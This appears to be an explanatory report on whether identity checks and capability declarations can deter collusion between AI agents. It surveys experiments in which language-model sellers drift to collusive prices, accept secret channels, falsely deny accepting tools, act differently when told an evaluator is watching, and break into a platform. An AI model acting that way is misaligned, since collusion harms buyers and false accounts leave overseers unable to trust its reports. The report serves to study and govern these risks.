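# Identity checks and capability declarations between AI agents as a defence against collusion and emergent behaviour

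## Agents from different organisations and the proposed safeguard

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools, observe the result and continue. Companies and private users run such agents to buy, sell, book and negotiate, and agents from different organisations increasingly deal with each other. Identity checks and capability declarations are a proposed safeguard for these dealings. Each agent proves which agent it is and who is responsible for it, and its operator publishes a machine-readable statement of what it can do. Proponents hope this disclosure will deter harmful coordination between agents, or at least make it easier to notice and trace.

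### What an agent is and why agents meet

The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides an agent into three parts. The model plans, a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, and a scaffold adds tools, memory and connections to other services. One specification can run many times at once, and each running copy, or instance, has its own context and behaves as a separate entity. This complicates identity, because ten instances of one specification could reasonably count as one agent or as ten.

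An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterparty is the agent on the other side of a dealing. Dealings between two agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies, they found mostly internal agents whose work staff could check, and tightly restricted agents that served customers. But dealings with an agent on only one side already happen on a large scale. Agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, who are still human, and large retailers use pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. Consumers' own agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, also use services that companies built for people, so a company's agent can end up dealing with another agent even if the company never planned for it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite figures from the network company Cloudflare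 that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%, though they do not give the base for that rise.

For example, two shops, Alder and Birch, might sell the same coffee grinder in an online marketplace. Each has a pricing agent instructed to maximise profit. A buyer sends a third agent to find the grinder at the best price. The marketplace's terms forbid sellers and their agents from fixing prices.

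### Collusion and emergent behaviour

Collusion has no universal definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sense as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. A working definition for agents is coordination that benefits the agents taking part, at the expense of others and against the rules they work under. This definition leaves out secrecy because two pricing agents may well collude openly.

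In the grinder market, the agents would collude openly if Alder's agent messaged Birch's agent to propose that both shops hold the price at $90, and Birch's agent agreed. Tacit collusion needs no messages. Each agent tracks the other's prices and adjusts its own. It matches price cuts, which leaves both shops with thinner margins, and often follows increases. After enough rounds, both prices sit well above the competitive level. In covert, or steganographic, collusion, the agents hide their communication inside something innocent, such as the wording of a product listing or the timing of a price change. Reid and colleagues separate these forms because they call for different controls. A monitor that reads messages can catch open collusion but not tacit collusion, which involves no messages. The researchers also warn against training agents to satisfy such a monitor, since that rewards whichever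 form of coordination the monitor misses.

Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between open and tacit collusion will apply to AI systems, whose communication may look nothing like human communication. They also point out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause. If Alder and Birch rent the same underlying model, their agents may set similar prices simply because they process the same data in the same way. Whether that counts as collusion is partly a legal question, and existing law may not cover it. It is also hard to say what intent would mean here. Reid and colleagues use "collusion" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without making any claim about intent, and that seems the safest usage.

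Collusion also differs from most agent failures in whom it harms. Reid and colleagues note that the organisation that deployed the agent typically gains, while collusion harms consumers and the integrity of the market. Alder's owner has little reason to ask why margins improved in the spring, so the pressure to investigate has to come from outside the organisation.

Emergent behaviour is a wider category. Hammond and colleagues define it as behaviour that a complex whole exhibits but none of its interacting parts exhibits when viewed individually. Their example is a termite colony, which builds a mound although a single termite may be incapable of building one. For agents, the practical test is whether a group behaves in a way that no principal specified and that no one would predict from descriptions of the individual agents. Suppose thousands of buyers' agents watch the grinder market.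 When Alder cuts its price by a dollar, they all switch to Alder at once. Alder's agent responds to the surge by raising the price, so they all switch to Birch, and the cycle repeats. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of mass switching as a way for independent decisions to destabilise a market.

The switching cycle is emergent behaviour but not collusion. A price-fixing deal that two owners order their agents to make is collusion, but it isn't emergent because the owners planned it. Tacit collusion between agents told only to maximise profit is both. It is probably the most difficult case for any safeguard that relies on disclosure, because there may be no plan that anyone could disclose.

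Much of this vocabulary comes from the taxonomy in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ, and collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Collusion is therefore a type of failure in this taxonomy, while emergence is a factor that can lead to failure.

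### Four questions about an arriving agent

When the buyer's agent contacts Alder's, Alder might want to know which agent this is, who is responsible for it, what it is allowed to do and what it is able to do. Discussions of "agent identity" often treat these as the same question. Flanagan (2026) separates several of them in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet.

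The answer to "who is this agent?" could name a piece of software or one running instance of it. If the buyer's agent creates a subagent to compare delivery times, it isn't obvious which of the two Alder needs to recognise. An identifier is a name or number that picks out one agent, deployment or instance. Authentication checks that an agent controls the secret key belonging to the identifier it presents.

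Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, because if an agent overspends or buys something its user had ruled out, some person or company has to bear the loss. A stable identifier doesn't show who is responsible. The buyer's agent could present the same identifier on every visit for a year, and Alder might still not know whom to sue.

An agent's permissions depend on delegation, a principal's signed grant of limited authority. A buyer, for example, might authorise one purchase of up to $100. Flanagan observes that the name of the software "tells me remarkably little" about whether to permit a request, and that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) similarly argues that an identity layer will identify an agent to a service without settling whether the service should grant it access.

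Capability is separate from identity and permission. An agent with permission to spend $100 may also be able to write code, open accounts or bargain far better than its counterparty. A capability declaration is meant to cover such abilities through a published, machine-readable statement of what the agent can do. Official work has concentrated on identity and authorisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards body NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask about identification, authentication, authorisation and delegation, but include no separate heading for capability. Hadfield and colleagues come closer with an "agent profile" that lists the underlying models, the evaluations they have undergone, the provider, the principal and the scope of the agent's authority.

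Many users erase the distinctions by giving an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes this as a common pattern. Alder's logs would then record the agent's orders as the buyer's, and nobody could later separate the buyer's actions from the agent's.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

The checks rely on cryptography, starting with a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation.

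A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and verification fails if even a single character of the message has changed. Alder's system can authenticate the buyer's agent by sending it a random number and asking it to sign and return the number. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper cannot pass the check by replaying an old answer.

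A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and with a sound hash function there is no practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If Birch's operator publishes the hash of its capability declaration, anyone who holds that hash can detect later edits to the declaration but cannot tell from the hash whether the original was true.

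A certificate ties a public key, which is anonymous on its own, to a name. The issuer checks, by its own procedure, that a key belongs to Birch Ltd, then signs a statement saying so, with an expiry date. A certificate is one type of credential, which is a signed statement about an agent that others can check, such as who owns it or which test it passed. Whoever checks a credential must trust the issuer and needs a way to learn whether the issuer has revoked it, meaning withdrawn it early.

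A valid signature shows that the sender had access to a private key. It doesn't show that nobody else has copied the key, that the agent using it behaves fairly, or which model is running. Identifying the model requires attestation, which is evidence that often comes from secure hardware. Many deployments use something weaker than a signature. NIST warns that agents often carry static keys and tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

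### Three settings

How much a check can achieve depends on who can require it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under what they call singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If Alder has a stock agent and a pricing agent, Alder can set the permissions of both, read both logs and switch either off. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with common rules. An agreement fixes obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, and the organisations share infrastructure such as message formats, an identity system and monitoring. The grinder market is federated in this sense. Neither shop can inspect the other's agent, but the marketplace can require an identity or a declaration as a condition of selling. In an open environment, there is no central authority,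 counterparties distrust each other by default, and common standards bind only those who adopt them.

The buyer's agent falls under the shared rules if the buyer has logged in and accepted the marketplace's terms. But Reid and colleagues place customers who have not authenticated, or who cannot be relied on to keep to the terms, in the open setting, even though they use the same shop. A service may not be able to tell which kind of customer it is dealing with. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, notes that some agents now sign their traffic, while others act inside the customer's own browser session and may look exactly like the customer. Loosemore therefore pairs identity checks with limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation or a way to undo. These limits still work on an agent that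 presents no evidence.

Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first effort to enterprise uses, the easier case, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which they may address later. This order makes sense for a standards project, but it postpones guidance on settings where agents of rival companies meet.

### Who is asking for agent identities

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a workshop on governing multi-agent AI at a 2026 conference in Paris. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Foundation's notice for a follow-up seminar. The Foundation's *New Memo*, dated 2 September 2026, summarises the result as five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. "Identify" covers standardised agent IDs, model registries and infrastructure for attribution and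 accountability. Collusion appears under "evaluate", as something to look for when testing agents together. Under this division, identities help establish who is responsible for an incident, while other tools are needed to detect collusion.

Hadfield and colleagues make a similar demand on security grounds. After agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI, but a malicious operator who covered its tracks might leave the victims with no one to pursue. They want identification requirements to rise with the stakes, much as people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. The earlier *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that unique identifiers would support trust by making reputation systems possible, as in online marketplaces where traders are otherwise close to anonymous. Hammond and colleagues add that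 reputation works only if someone monitors what agents do, and that an agent could also earn a reputation for carrying out its threats.

Government bodies are moving in the same direction for ordinary security reasons. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. The NIST draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

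Flanagan is more cautious. Some purposes need no identification, and an identifier that several services recognise would let them piece together one person's activities. Agents pose a greater privacy risk than web tracking did, because a request can reveal a person's goals and constraints. For example, the grinder buyer may not want every shop to learn the $100 limit.

### The safeguard as a chain of claims

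Most of these proposals are meant to provide accountability in general. Identities and declarations must meet stricter requirements to defend against collusion and unplanned group behaviour.

1. **Identities are genuine.** The agent that presents Birch's identifier really is Birch's, and one party isn't posing as many.
2. **Identities lead to someone accountable.** Behind the identifier stands a person or company that a marketplace or court can reach, even if the agent itself ran for two minutes and no longer exists.
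3. **Declarations are true.** The agent has the capabilities its operator lists and no important ones that the operator left out, and the list still holds after the next model update.
4. **Declarations say something about the group.** Accurate descriptions of Alder's agent and Birch's agent, read side by side, give some warning of what the two will do together.
5. **Others can notice misconduct and punish it.** Someone has the data to tell a collusive price from a competitive one, and a penalty large enough to outweigh the profit.
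6. **Disclosure does not itself help the colluders.** Knowing exactly whom it faces, and what that counterparty can do, doesn't make it easier for Alder's agent to settle into a shared high price.

The claims don't all depend on one another. Tracing a culprit after the fact requires genuine identities, an accountable party and some way of noticing the problem, but it could work without capability declarations. Advance warning requires declarations that are true and informative about the group. The claim about disclosure matters for both, because a scheme could meet every other condition and still leave buyers worse off.

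*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on language models in simulated markets, cites Idowu and colleagues on open problems in collusion research, including attributing an outcome to particular agents, the fluidity of agents' identities, telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and colluders who adapt to countermeasures. Better credentials would help with fluid identities and, to a degree, with attribution, but would do little to distinguish collusion from cooperation. The price of a grinder can still drift up to $90 even though the marketplace already knows who Alder and Birch are and has contracts with both. How much the safeguard must rely on detecting collusion rather than checking identities depends on how readily agents collude without being told to.

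## Evidence that AI agents collude

Two sellers in the same market both earn more if they keep prices high, but either could earn even more for a while by undercutting the other. Economists have a simple condition for when the high price can last. It explains why agents might collude without being told to, and economists can use it to predict which changes to a market should make collusion harder.

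### When a high price can last

A seller's profit per round is C while both sellers collude, D in a round when it undercuts its rival, and N in every round after collusion breaks down. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A seller with d = 0.9 values $100 in the next round as much as $90 now. We assume that each seller responds to any undercutting by charging the competitive price forever, which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy.

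Undercutting earns a seller an extra D − C once. From the next round on, the seller loses C − N every round, and the value today of all those losses is d/(1 − d) × (C − N). Collusion holds if the gain is no larger than the loss:

D − C ≤ d/(1 − d) × (C − N)

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two shops in the grinder market, can split a profit of 100 per round equally when both charge the high price, so C = 50. A shop that undercuts the other by a cent takes all the customers, so D is about 100. After a price war neither shop makes a profit, so N = 0. The condition becomes 50 ≤ d/(1 − d) × 50, which holds when d is at least 0.5. If n sellers share the 100 equally, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.8 for five.

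Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same threshold for two sellers, then extend the model to sellers who miss some of each other's price cuts. If a rival notices a cut with probability r, the expected loss is r times its former size, and the threshold for Alder and Birch becomes 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 0.67 if a rival notices half of all cuts, and no amount of patience is enough if it notices none.

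Under this condition, each seller only has to expect the same rival tomorrow and notice when that rival cuts its price, which is easy in a market with two shops and public prices. The sellers don't need an agreement or the name of each other's owner. Only experiments can show whether agents will reach a high price in the first place, because permanent competition is also stable, however patient the sellers are.

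### A payoff test for collusion

Experimenters need a test for collusion that doesn't depend on an agent's intentions. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes one based only on payoffs, and *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies it to language models.

The test compares a baseline set of strategies with an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive if it meets three conditions:

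- There are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody is both.
- Every colluder's expected return is higher than under the baseline.
- Every victim's expected return is lower than under the baseline.

Strong collusion also requires both sets of strategies to be Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion because language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies.

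In the grinder market, the baseline would be competitive pricing, the colluders the two shops, and the victims the buyers. Both a written pact and a silent drift to $90 would count as collusion. The result depends heavily on the baseline, so the test would miss collusion if prices were already collusive when measurement began. The test also takes no account of rules. Two shops that share a delivery van, cut their costs and win customers from a third would count as weak colluders, even though no rule forbids sharing a van. Defining collusion as coordination against the rules the agents work under would exclude that case, but someone would have to decide what the rules are.

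### From learning algorithms to language models

Q-learning programs, which are far simpler than language models, reached collusive prices before language models did. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each situation, tries out prices, and updates the table with the resulting profits. Calvano and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Keppo and colleagues, found that identical Q-learning sellers learned to collude without communicating. The sellers still colluded when their costs or demand differed, when demand was random, and when the number of firms changed. Other economists later found that small details, such as the rule for trying out new prices, could change the result.

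The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This pattern suggests coordination, because a station that had merely become better at pricing should have gained regardless of what its neighbours did. However, data on margins alone can't show how the programs arrived at their prices.

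Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025) then gave the seller's job to language models. These also reached prices above the competitive level, possibly faster than learning algorithms do. The wording of the prompt changed how far prices rose, but they stayed above the competitive level, even with random demand or products of unequal quality. Speed matters in practice because, under the usual convergence test, a Q-learning program's preferred prices must stay unchanged for 100,000 rounds in a row, which few shops could wait for. A language model has already been trained on textbook accounts of price competition when it sets its first price.

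Later work extended the finding beyond posted prices. Zeng and Rudzicz cite experiments in which language models divided up markets for several goods and in which sellers coordinated in auctions. Researchers have also shown that agents can coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary communication.

### What weakens collusion between pricing agents

Most of these experiments used identical or nearly identical agents, which is unrealistic because rival companies use different models, prompts and data. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time. Their seller agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Each round, an agent received its production cost of $1, its discount factor, its previous plan, and up to 100 rounds of past prices, sales and profits, but not the demand formula. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and the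 price that would maximise their joint profit was $1.92.

Prices counted as settled once they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. If they hadn't settled by round 1,000, the run stopped. Each row below averages ten runs. "Patient" means a discount factor of 0.95, and "short-sighted" means 0. Where prices never settled, the figure is the lowest price in the last round.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds to settle |
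|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient language model and fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| Patient language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
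| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | never |

The patient sellers had no instructions to collude and no way to send messages. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned avoiding a price war. Keppo and colleagues treat such passages as only suggestive, because a model's stated reasoning may not be what produces its choice.

Mixing a patient seller with a short-sighted one roughly halved the price increase. Under the incentive condition, collusion should fail altogether, because the short-sighted seller has a discount factor of 0 and should always undercut. Part of the remaining 10% increase can be explained without collusion. When one seller charges a high price, even a rival that cares only about today's profit does best by raising its own price somewhat. In one typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and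 the short-sighted seller charged $1.60. The paper's demand formula puts the short-sighted seller's best reply at roughly $1.55.

Unequal information had a larger effect, cutting the increase from 22% to 7%. The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own near $1.60. The better-informed seller tested higher prices, got no response, and settled at $1.55 to take more of the market. This fits the prediction that sellers can collude only if they can notice a price cut.

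The number of sellers seems to matter less than the table suggests. All the table's percentages are relative to $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Under the paper's demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Relative to those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. In the five-seller runs, the sellers never settled on a common price, but they were still charging well above the competitive level at the end.

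The findings on mixed algorithms also call for caution. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevents coordination entirely, because the program can't interpret the model's signals. The pair's prices never settled, but a program that keeps jumping between prices will fail a stability test whatever the average price is. When the Q-learning program kept learning, prices ended 8% above the competitive level, about the same as with unequal information.

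A difference in ability gave buyers almost no protection. When one seller used a 14-billion-parameter model, the sellers took more than twice as long to agree, but the final price hardly changed. The larger model held its price steady, and the smaller one eventually followed. If capability declarations showed that Alder's agent was much stronger than Birch's, a marketplace would therefore have no reason to monitor the two agents less closely.

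The results also depend on the model. In a smaller follow-up with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, two patient sellers charged $2.31, 57% above the competitive price. They would have earned the most at $1.92, so they colluded strongly but not very profitably. Unequal information reduced the increase only to 42%, removing about a quarter of it, compared with about two-thirds for DeepSeek-R1, so a marketplace couldn't count on restricted data to keep prices competitive.

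An instruction to avoid collusion worked far better. Patient GPT-5-mini sellers with that instruction in their prompt charged about $1.04, barely above cost. However, Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add it, and regulators may have no way to check for it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) also found that coordination depends on what agents can see. Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, with each share proportional to the bid. In one version, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. Under competition, each would bid 0.5 and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they would still get half each, but their profits would rise to 0.9 and the operator's revenue would fall from 1.0 to 0.2. The researchers call this cooperation, but under the payoff test it would count as collusion against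 the operator.

The successful prompt gave these agents a lot of help by explaining the benefit of lower bids, suggesting a low bid as a signal, and telling them to match cooperation and punish exploitation. When simply told to maximise total profit, they changed their behaviour only slowly. The experiment is therefore evidence that these agents can collude, but not much evidence that they tend to. With more than two agents, they approached the best joint outcome only when they could see each individual action, not just the totals.

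### Collusion in words and in actions

Prices are easy to measure, but much of what agents do together doesn't involve them. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents with a shared goal, such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. It gives two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they work against the others, and compares the outcome with matching runs that have no such channel.

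The researchers measure collusion in both messages and actions. A separate language model reads the messages and scores them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. For actions, the researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is the extra reward the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. It rises if the pair takes the best tasks and leaves the others with poor ones.

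Across 19 models, the private channel raised the message score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) is compatible with no effect. Eleven models showed some gain in advantage, about as many as would be expected by chance. Fifteen showed a gain when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant gain without that instruction in a follow-up with 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it because its earlier result was high.

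Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then choose ordinary actions. Some of those plans may not have been collusive. A rise of half a point is small on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one sample message from a private channel, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes avoiding duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to talk.

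Agents' messages are a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. The models whose messages looked most suspicious weren't the ones whose pairs gained most, and across models the correlation between suspicion and gain was weak, negative and not statistically significant. A marketplace operator who judged agents only by their messages could accuse harmless pairs and miss profitable ones.

When the researchers instructed hospital agents to collude, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. For an overseer with limited time, knowing which agent controls a shared resource may be more useful than knowing which agent is most capable.

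### Willingness to join a secret alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz use two four-player games to study the decision to acquire a means of colluding separately from its later use. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, make claims about them, and risk elimination if a challenge goes against them. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The researchers offer one player a secret tool, either a private channel or a series of strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. The offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and refusing carries no penalty. The tool becomes active only if the partner also agrees.

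Ten of twelve models accepted both the channel and the hints at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer until the language about unfairness was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Someone who wanted agents to collude would therefore choose the neutral wording. Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16%.

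The instruction to win only partly explains why the models accepted hints and private channels. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still accepted every offer of a private channel. All eight open-weight models behaved the same with or without the instruction.

A single agent that refuses to collude can also protect a group. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose the player run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of cases. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

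In tests with four small open-weight models, the agents played differently once the private channel was active. In Liar's Bar, allied players challenged 97.6% of the time without the tool and 30.7% of the time with it. Their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, while the other players' score fell from 3.89 to 3.06, which meets the definition of weak collusion. Nearly three-quarters of the private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. However, the hints told partners not to challenge each other, so the results are weaker evidence of a tendency to collude.

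Four newer models responded differently to the explicitly unfair offer. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both tools, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and always refused the hints. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time, and GPT-5.5 accepted them 10% and 28% of the time. All four always accepted the channel when the wording was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints less often when told that an evaluator could see its decision (36%) than when told that one could not (68%).

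The experimenters then asked agents that had accepted a tool under neutral wording whether they had accepted it. In 72 of 456 cases the agent denied it, and in 65 of those it also kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the questioner had no access to the record of the decision. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool and Claude Opus 5 never did. Any scheme that relies on an agent's own account of its tools is therefore at risk from false denials. The operator's records are better evidence, provided that outsiders can check them.

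### Whether collusion follows the model

If some models collude and others don't, a credential that names the underlying model could give useful warning. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) offers some support for this idea. It examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals, each with private documents and instructions, and derives from them a taxonomy of 20 types of failure, including collusion.

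In one vehicle market experiment, several buyers' agents negotiated with a seller's agent. In some runs, the buyers' instructions encouraged them to compare notes and choose one buyer to close the deal. Certain models then colluded in almost every market and every repetition, while others consistently refused, whichever model ran the seller. In one run, a judge scored the buyers for collusion on a ten-point scale, giving 9 to those running in Codex and Cursor and 1 to the two Claude buyers. The Codex buyer asked another buyer to hold back an offer so that the seller wouldn't see two competing bids. The buyer running on Claude Opus 5 replied to a similar request by calling it "bid rigging and market allocation".

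No model in the vehicle market colluded without encouragement. That experiment tested whether buyers would agree in writing to hold back, while the pricing experiments measured a silent drift in prices over hundreds of rounds, so the results need not conflict. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the buyers' behaviour tacit, although the buyers they quote made their arrangements in plain messages.

The evidence that each model has a fixed willingness to collude is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran Claude models only in Claude Code and GPT models only in Codex, so the surrounding software could account for some of the difference. The ranking also changes between experiments. Claude Opus 5 refused to rig bids in the vehicle market but always accepted the explicitly unfair channel in Liar's Bar. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always refused that channel, although the Codex buyers, which ran on GPT-5.6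 models, readily colluded over vehicles. A model's name may help predict its behaviour in a market where someone has already tested that model, but there is little reason to treat the name as evidence of honesty in general.

### Known identities did not prevent collusion

The experimenters in all these studies had more information than any marketplace is likely to get. They chose the models, wrote the instructions and recorded every action. However, they recognised collusion by comparing the results with a benchmark. Keppo and colleagues could call $1.80 a collusive price because they had written the demand formula and could calculate that competition would produce a price of $1.47. A marketplace that knows exactly who runs Alder and Birch still doesn't know the competitive price.

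The agents knew less about each other, but enough to recognise a rival. In the pricing experiments they faced the same numbered sellers in every round. In Liar's Bar and Cleanup they had fixed names such as Mike and Quinn. The vehicle buyers knew each other's names and could consult a directory of other agents and their advertised capabilities. That directory resembles the disclosure that proponents of the safeguard want, but it didn't stop the willing buyers from colluding.

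In Yao and colleagues' experiments, cooperation fell short in the version that gave agents the least information, reporting only totals. Together with the effect of hidden price histories, this suggests that colluders benefit from knowing who did what. It isn't evidence about legal identity, since none of the main comparisons replaced a colluding partner partway through or varied whether an agent knew who owned its counterparty.

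Identity did help the investigators in one respect, because Nakamura and colleagues' measure of advantage works only if the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs, and an auditor who checked them all would expect some to look suspicious by chance. Records of which agents shared a channel would leave fewer pairs to check, and stable identifiers would make such records possible.

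### Evidence from deployed systems

There is very little public evidence that deployed language-model agents collude with one another. In January 2026 Keppo and colleagues wrote that companies had started using these models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. They noted that Anthropic let Claude run a small shop and that Delta Air Lines announced it uses generative AI for part of its domestic ticket pricing. These examples show that the models set prices, but not that they collude. Reid and colleagues found that few companies' agents dealt with one another yet, so there may have been little collusion to find.

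The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest real incident of agents coordinating against the rules, and Nakamura and colleagues cite it as a reason to study collusion through message boards. But those agents all came from OpenAI and were taking part in an evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence of whether agents working for rival companies would collude in a market.

The evidence is stronger for pricing software in general. The German petrol study comes from a real market, and the US Department of Justice has brought a case against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, over the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. The drop from 22% to 7% in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment supports the reasoning behind that case, although GPT-5-mini's smaller drop suggests that restricting data would not always be enough. The competitors were not anonymous in either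 market, since petrol stations operate under their own names and RealPage knew who its customers were.

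## How an agent proves its identity to another organisation

Tracing or punishing collusion requires knowing which organisation runs the agent at the other end of a connection. Websites and browsers have used the necessary cryptography for decades. Identifying agents is harder because they contact unfamiliar parties without a person watching, may exist for only a few minutes, and can change whenever their operator swaps the model.

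Suppose Alder, one of the two shops in the grinder market, is running out of stock. Its purchasing agent wants to order 200 grinders from the sales agent of Cedar, a wholesaler Alder has never dealt with. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full procedure for such a meeting and bases each agent's identity on an internet domain name.

### Registering an agent

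Cedar first generates a key pair on its own servers. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in a signing request, a short file that names the agent and is signed with the private key. The signature shows that the applicant holds the private key and hasn't just copied someone else's public key.

Cedar sends the file to a registration authority, a company that registers agents much as other companies register domain names. The application also includes the agent's domain (for example, sales.cedar.example), a version number, a display name and at least one address where the agent accepts requests. To check the domain, the authority gives Cedar a random value to publish on its web server or in its records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. If the value appears, the applicant controls the domain, but the authority learns nothing about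 the company behind it, such as whether it has any grinders to sell.

Cedar then qualifies for two certificates. The server certificate, the ordinary type that websites use, ties a key to the domain. The identity certificate ties a key to a name that combines the domain and version number, so Cedar needs a new one for every release. Industry rules bar public certificate authorities from putting that type of name in a certificate, so a private authority signs the identity certificate.

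Before it delivers the certificates, the registration authority records the registration in a transparency log, a public record that its operator can add to but cannot edit without being detected. The log is a safeguard against the registration authority itself. The authority never sees Cedar's private key, but hackers who took over the authority could issue a certificate in Cedar's name for a key of their own. A client that requires a log entry would reject the false certificate unless the hackers logged it. If they did, Cedar could find the entry and object.

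The log operator makes edits detectable by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies the hashes a client needs to recompute the root from that entry. For a log of a million entries, that takes only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

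Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the operators of the registration authority and the log collude, and one company may run both. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash regularly on an independent ledger, which prevents the operators from backdating entries or rewriting old ones. The operators could still add a false entry with the current date, so someone at Cedar has to watch the log.

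### The first meeting

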